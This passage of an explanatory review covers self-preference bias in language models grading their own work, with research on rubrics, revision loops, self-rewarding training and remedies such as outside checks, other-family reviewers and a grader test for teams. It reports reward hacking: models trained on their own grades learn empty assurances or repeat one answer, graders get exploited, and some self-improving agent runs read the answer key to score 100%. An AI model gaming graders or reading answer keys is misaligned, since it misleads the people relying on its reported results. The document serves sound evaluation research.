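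Mahbub and Feng also had a model rewrite code in a different style without changing what it did. Two Llama models chose between their own faulty programs and correct ones from six other models. With the rewritten code, their accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings and stayed the same in four. The samples were small. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy when choosing between its programs and GPT-3.5's rose from 23% to 55%, which would fit going from 5 to 12 correct choices out of 22.

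The researchers attribute these gains to weaker self-recognition, and across the reading questions, judges identified their own answers less often after the synonym changes. But in the comparison with GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy more than doubled after its code was rewritten, even though it identified its own code about 14% of the time both before and after. Familiarity could also explain the gain, since rewriting an answer in another style may make it less predictable to the model that wrote it.

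Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If style were the only cause, the preference should have disappeared. Instead, judges identified their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more strongly. They seemed to choose the answer that matched their own conclusion. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning cannot hide this correlated error.

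Style still mattered when the researchers set it against content. They paired the other model's correct answer with reasons written by the judge, and the judge's own wrong answer with reasons written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, although it contradicted their original one. The weaker judges tended to prefer the other model's reasons, even when those reasons supported a wrong answer.

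### Detailed rubrics

A developer can also replace an overall mark with a list of yes-or-no questions. This might seem to leave less room for favouritism, because "does the function return an empty list when `n` is zero?" has a more definite answer than "is this good code?" The list also makes the grader check cases it might otherwise miss, as long as the person writing the questions has thought of them.

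However, precise questions don't remove the bias. In the programming tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, the researchers also compared answers of similar difficulty. The ratio was then between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and zero in the easiest group. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so these large ratios compare fairly rare mistakes.

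The format of the grading criteria somewhat affects how much a model favors its own answers. Pombal and colleagues gave nine open models the same criteria in several formats and had them judge whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding commas. Self-preference was strongest when models compared two answers directly. It was weaker with yes-or-no questions, but not clearly weaker than when models read all the criteria and gave one overall score. Asking the questions one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking them all together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a model to explain away a failure in its own answer.

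Rubrics for medical advice include less definite questions, such as whether a reply communicates well. On these, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more out of 100 than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 points more. Questions about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference, as did questions that deduct points for a fault. In the instruction-following test, removing questions on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias. A developer could also use disagreement to find questions that need rewriting.

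Wahi reports that improvement levelled off over six rounds of rewriting a rubric for code quality, and that the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The judges gave too much credit for tidy structure and descriptive names, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. Anthropic's engineer was more positive about several rounds of rewriting, but judged the results by reading logs and using the applications, while Wahi measured agreement with reference marks. Those marks were also imperfect, because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code projects, and a language model adjusted to match the engineers' scores marked the rest.

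## Does the bias grow when a model acts on its own grades, and what stops it?

The bias often grows when a model acts on its own grades. When a model revises an answer until its own grade improves, the grade tends to rise faster than the quality. The same can happen when a model is trained on its own grades, although some models improved a great deal before their accuracy fell. The most dependable remedy is evidence from outside the model, such as test results or a small number of known answers. A grader from another model family can also help, but different models share many errors.

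### How a grade rises without a better answer

Suppose a model gives its fix `items[-n:]` a 6 out of 10 and criticises it for lacking a comment. It adds a comment and gives the new version a 7. Then it adds a note on how negative indexing works and raises the grade to 8. The function still returns the whole list when `n` is zero, because the model only improved what it noticed while grading, and it missed this bug each time.

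Acting on a model's own grades can inflate them even if the grader is right on average. Suppose three drafts all deserve a 6, and the grader gives them a 5, a 6 and a 7. A program that keeps the highest-rated draft will report a 7, which is one point too high. More drafts or more rounds give it more chances to find a version that the grader overrates.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect on code. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and graded them, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. With one program per problem, the model's approval rate was 20 points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the model picked the program it graded highest out of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

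### Ten rounds of revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated revision, though its models are now old. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation, which gave a score from −25 to 0, and then revised it. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The other two tasks were writing a text with about 30 required words and solving maths problems.

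They described the bias with two statistics. Let *x* be the model's score for an answer minus the true score, and let *y* be the same difference for a second answer. Then

$$\text{bias}=\text{mean of }x \qquad\qquad \text{skewness}=1-\frac{\text{mean of }|x-y|}{\text{mean of }|x+y|}$$

The means in the second formula cover all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself.

The bias is the average amount by which the model overrates its answers. The skewness measures how lopsided its errors are, and is 0 if the model overrates and underrates by the same amounts equally often, and 1 if it overrates every answer by the same amount. Skewness is useful because errors can cancel out in the average. For example, if a model underrates two answers by 1 point each and overrates a third by 2, its bias is 0 but its skewness is 0.25.

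For most of the translations, an automatic measure stood in for the true score. For Yoruba, a person also rated 50 examples from three of the models, with these results:

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at the start | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

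The models' scores for their own translations rose, but the person found no measurable improvement, so the bias grew. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 mistranslated it as being about rats that had developed diabetes. It then revised the sentence twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the mistake in. The person scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, a perfect score.

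The revisions made the text more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. In the task with required words, GPT-3.5 included more of them at first. Its bias rose sharply around the fifth round, when few obvious omissions were left.

Part of this growth is the selection effect described above, because the program kept only revisions that the model scored higher. Even a grader with random errors and no favouritism would have shown some growth. Xu and colleagues also compared each model's scores with the truth but not with its scores for other models' revisions, so the bias they measured combines general leniency with self-preference. One experiment does suggest that style plays a role. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations from another system. When each model rewrote these translations in its own words, their quality fell but the model's ratings rose.

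The bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the two smaller ones kept growing. Accurate feedback made more difference than model size. When a separate program compared each translation with a reference translation and gave the model the location and severity of each error, all three models that received this feedback improved. GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice, and the score a person gave it rose from −11 to −1. The program didn't supply the corrections, so GPT-4 could fix the sentence once the errors were pointed out. But the program needed a reference translation, which people who ask for a translation don't usually have.

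Newer studies also suggest stopping early. In *GIER* (2025), most of the gains came in the first three rounds. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), an AI system revised its advice to rice growers ten times. Crop scientists' average rating rose from 3.68 to 4.91 by the third revision, then fell to 2.64 by the last. Language models' ratings rose from 4.78 to 6.21 and then fell only to 5.18. Someone relying on the models' ratings would therefore have chosen the last version over the first, which the crop scientists rated about a point higher.

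Starting again can work better than revising. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it revised its earlier attempts, whereas a majority vote over new attempts became more accurate as more attempts were added.

### When the grade becomes a reward

Training can turn a grade into a lasting change in the model. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores each one, and the software subtracts the average score:

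$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the grader gives four answers approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so *A* is +0.3 for the first answer and −0.3 for the last. If the first answer is fluent but wrong, training pushes the model most strongly towards answers like it. The new weights affect everything the model writes later, including its grades if the same weights are used for grading.

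Training a model on its own grades can work well at first and then fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward depended on how likely the model was to answer "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers as the reward. With much longer training, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances, such as the claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

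A model can also exploit a reward for consistency. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. On the third, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because every answer then matches the most common one.

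In other experiments, training on self-given grades never raised accuracy. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Training then favoured the answers that the model approved over those it rejected. After two rounds, the approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy had stayed at about 20%. In a control run with the true answers as the reward, the approval rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflation came from the self-given grades, not the training method. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

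In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested how much the grader matters. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against several graders with fixed weights, for a total of 12 generator-grader pairs. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's results on problems it hadn't trained on, before training and after 150 steps.

| Grader | Answers approved | Answers right |
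|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The first row is the closest to self-grading, because the grader has the same size and family as the generator. By the end, it approved nearly everything, and the generator's accuracy had fallen by 18 points. Better graders were harder to fool, but even the largest one didn't help the generator improve. That grader approved a solution that, after a series of correct steps, added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When the reward was based on the true answers, the same generator gained about 5 points.

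Training can also pass a grader's biases on to the model it grades. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased graders toward certain words or toward answers that praise themselves. During training, the reward from the biased grader kept rising, while the reward without the added bias stalled or fell.

### What separates the successes

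The large gains came where training on correct verdicts also produced large gains, so there was something the model could learn from its own grades. In Zhou's main experiment, even training on the true answers added only 3 points, so there was little to gain. There was also a lot of room for the approval rate to rise above accuracy. That gap can be at most the share of wrong answers, which is 80 points when 20% of answers are right and 16 points when 84% are.

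The grader also has to be accurate on the answers the generator currently writes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this by reversing some of the verdicts that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers in safety training. They treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct, so GPT-5's errors could affect the exact figures. When the model's verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 85% of the time, the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. At about 81% agreement, quality barely changed, and at 72% it fell by 13 points. How much agreement is needed depends on the model and the task. The quality of Llama 3.2 3B's answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any reversed verdicts.

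To separate the harm done by wrong verdicts from the harm done by a worsening grader, they then gave two runs the same first update at 72% agreement. Quality fell by a further 12.8 points in the run where the grader kept changing with the model, but by only 0.1 points in the run where they froze the grader. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also traces collapse to rewards produced by the model being trained, and finds training steadier when the reward doesn't depend directly on the current model.

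Freezing the grader doesn't remove the faults it already has. Zhu and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, which gives the generator no consistent fault to exploit. Wang's graders were also frozen, but their faults were consistent and the generators exploited them.

Clear instructions can close some of these gaps. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model graded the solutions, using one of four prompts. With the three less explicit prompts, the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. With the most explicit one, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the arithmetic. These puzzles are easy to check, which helps. When the same model wrote, solved and graded its own integration problems, it improved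 by 8% and then stopped, probably because the grader had reached its limit.

A few known answers can keep accuracy from falling during training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy on a small labelled set peaks. Rentschler and Roberts instead showed the grader the true answer in some of its prompts. When 10% of prompts included the answer, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that otherwise ended in collapse. With 1%, it slipped only slightly.

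### Making the grader answer first

Zhou found that the bias can be reduced without known answers by making the grader write its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. After training had made the generator's mistakes more convincing, a grader told to recalculate and to reject when unsure still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, it approved 1.2%, even though it could still see the generator's answer. A version that solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer did about as well, and accepted 97% of right answers. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, false approvals didn't increase, but accuracy didn't improve either.

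This remedy would look less effective in ordinary self-grading, where the grader's own answer may contain the same mistake as the answer it is grading. Here, the grader could solve 93% of the problems, while the generator, which wasn't allowed to reason, solved about 20%, so their errors were largely independent. The remedy also requires a capable grader. On programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter grader but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. It is also hard to apply to essays, which have no single answer to compare.

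### A reviewer from another family

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small pilot experiment that compares self-review with review by other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers, and three models reviewed each solution: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and revised once. Every reviewer judged the same solutions, so differences between reviewers can't come from one of them getting easier solutions.

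| Reviewer | Right at the end | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini itself | 58 | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64 | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected more than a third of its own right answers, so self-grading can be too harsh as well as too lenient. Gemini's critiques sometimes contained invented reasons. In one case, it changed the correct answer, 17, to 7 because of a geometrical argument that didn't apply.

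Most of these false rejections did no harm because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers when it revised. It changed the other three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have ended with 43 right answers, fewer than with no review. A reviewer can therefore be poor even when revision turns few right answers into wrong ones. Anyone who used the verdicts directly, for example to decide which answers to release, would still lose all 18 right answers.

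The improvement from 52 to 64 with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the improvement from 52 to 58 with self-review is not (p = 0.146). The difference between the two reviewers, 64 against 58, isn't significant either (p = 0.238), so the pilot doesn't establish that using the other family's model leads to more right answers. It does show that the two reviewers rejected right answers at very different rates. Gemini turned a wrong answer into a right one after 43% of gpt-oss-20b's rejections, compared with 15% of its own.

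Gemini and gpt-oss-20b may also differ in mathematical ability, so we can't attribute the difference in results to model family alone. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as approvals. gpt-oss-20b therefore caught at least the reported share of errors, but this way of counting may also have hidden some false rejections. To keep within the limit, all reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and a solution without its opening steps may look unjustified. Each additional right answer took about 24,000 extra tokens with gpt-oss-20b and 26,000 with self-review. Llama's reviews doubled the tokens used for the task without changing any answers.

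### Panels and rotating graders

Using several graders helps when they differ in severity. Suppose one grader scores answers one point too high, another one point too low and a third correctly. If each grades a third of every model's answers, the errors cancel out in each model's average. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates graders in this way, so it needs no more grading than using one grader throughout.

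They tested it with five models that answered questions and graded all the answers. On MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions, Qwen2.5 7B rated itself joint first, but the full panel ranked it last. The researchers then repeatedly sampled five grades per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed 51% of the time with a single grader, 33% with a random grader for each answer, 27% when all five graded the same answer, and 20% with rotation.

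Rotating graders reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. If a model overrates its own answers by one point and grades a fifth of them, its average score is still 0.2 points too high. Rotation doesn't reduce errors that all the graders share, because the panel's own average was the standard of truth.

Graders often share errors, as the earlier calculations of a panel's independent votes showed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single grader matched or beat the panel of nine on all three language tasks. On one task, the grader scored 84.2% and the panel scored 77.7%. On another, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of judge and finds correlated errors there too.

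A grader from another family may also penalise a stronger generator for correct answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Training makes panels of graders even less reliable. Zhou had three graders from different families check the Qwen model's wrong answers after self-training. Even when all three had to agree, the panel approved 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. When the panel's approval was itself the reward, it approved 73%. Rentschler and Roberts also rewarded their model with the average verdict of four graders, but its accuracy still collapsed because it had learned phrases that earned high grades from most of them.

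### Outside checks

An outside check can stop the bias from growing because its result doesn't depend on whether the answer looks convincing. For example, running `items[-n:]` with `n` set to zero returns the whole list, however well the model has explained the code. The model can still write the critique. *WinSyn* (2026) describes a system for generating business questions and answers in which a language model criticises each draft, but a program with fixed rules decides whether it passes. The model revises a failed draft until it passes or reaches the round limit.

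This arrangement uses the model to suggest possible faults, which it does fairly well, and doesn't rely on it for approval. But the arrangement catches only the faults that the checks cover. If nobody writes a test for zero, the faulty fix passes, and if the model writes the tests itself, it may leave out the same case.

The model must also have no access to the answers. In Wahi's experiments on systems that improve themselves automatically, some runs found the answer key and read it. These runs scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, compared with 35% to 89% for runs that did not read it. A perfect score after a long loop is a reason to check how the system got it.

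Where outside checks are expensive, developers can save them for the approvals most likely to be wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreement on a factual claim is risky and sends those approvals to be checked against evidence.

### A test a team can run

Published results may not apply to a team's own tasks, but the team can test its grader on about 100 labelled answers. These should come from the generator the team uses, along with the conversations that produced them, because another model's answers or planted mistakes could hide self-attribution bias. People or outside checks label each answer right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict.

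The set needs enough wrong answers to compare graders. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers contain only about 10 wrong ones, which is too few. The team can add answers that failed in practice until perhaps 40% of the set is wrong. It should then report false approvals as a share of wrong answers and false rejections as a share of right ones, because overall accuracy would depend on how many failures it added.

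The team grades the same 100 answers under its current arrangement and then changes one thing at a time:

| What changes | Current arrangement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A question later in the same conversation | A new conversation with the original request and the same question |
| Instructions | The present wording | The new wording |
| Temperature | The present setting | A lower setting for the grader only, if the model allows it |
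| Grader | The same model | A model from another family |

Grading each answer several times shows how much the verdicts vary by chance.

Suppose the grader falsely approves 22 of the 40 wrong answers in the original conversation and 13 in a new one. Because it grades the same answers both times, the team can look at just those where the verdict changed. In the new conversation, the grader might catch 12 mistakes it had missed before and miss 3 it had caught. If there were no real difference between the conversations, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. A split of 10 to 5 would be much weaker evidence, since chance would produce one at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The team also makes the same comparison for the 60 right answers. If false rejections rose from 4 to 20, the grader may simply be harsher in the new conversation.

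Anyone who rewrites a grader's instructions after looking at its mistakes needs to run the final test on answers that weren't used for the rewrite. Wahi adjusted a grader's prompt on 15 code projects until its marks matched people's 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the marks matched 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects.

For a revision loop, the team should also label the first and last versions of a sample of answers as right or wrong, without telling the labellers which version is which. If the model's grades rise between the two versions but the share of right answers doesn't, the extra rounds are only improving the grades.
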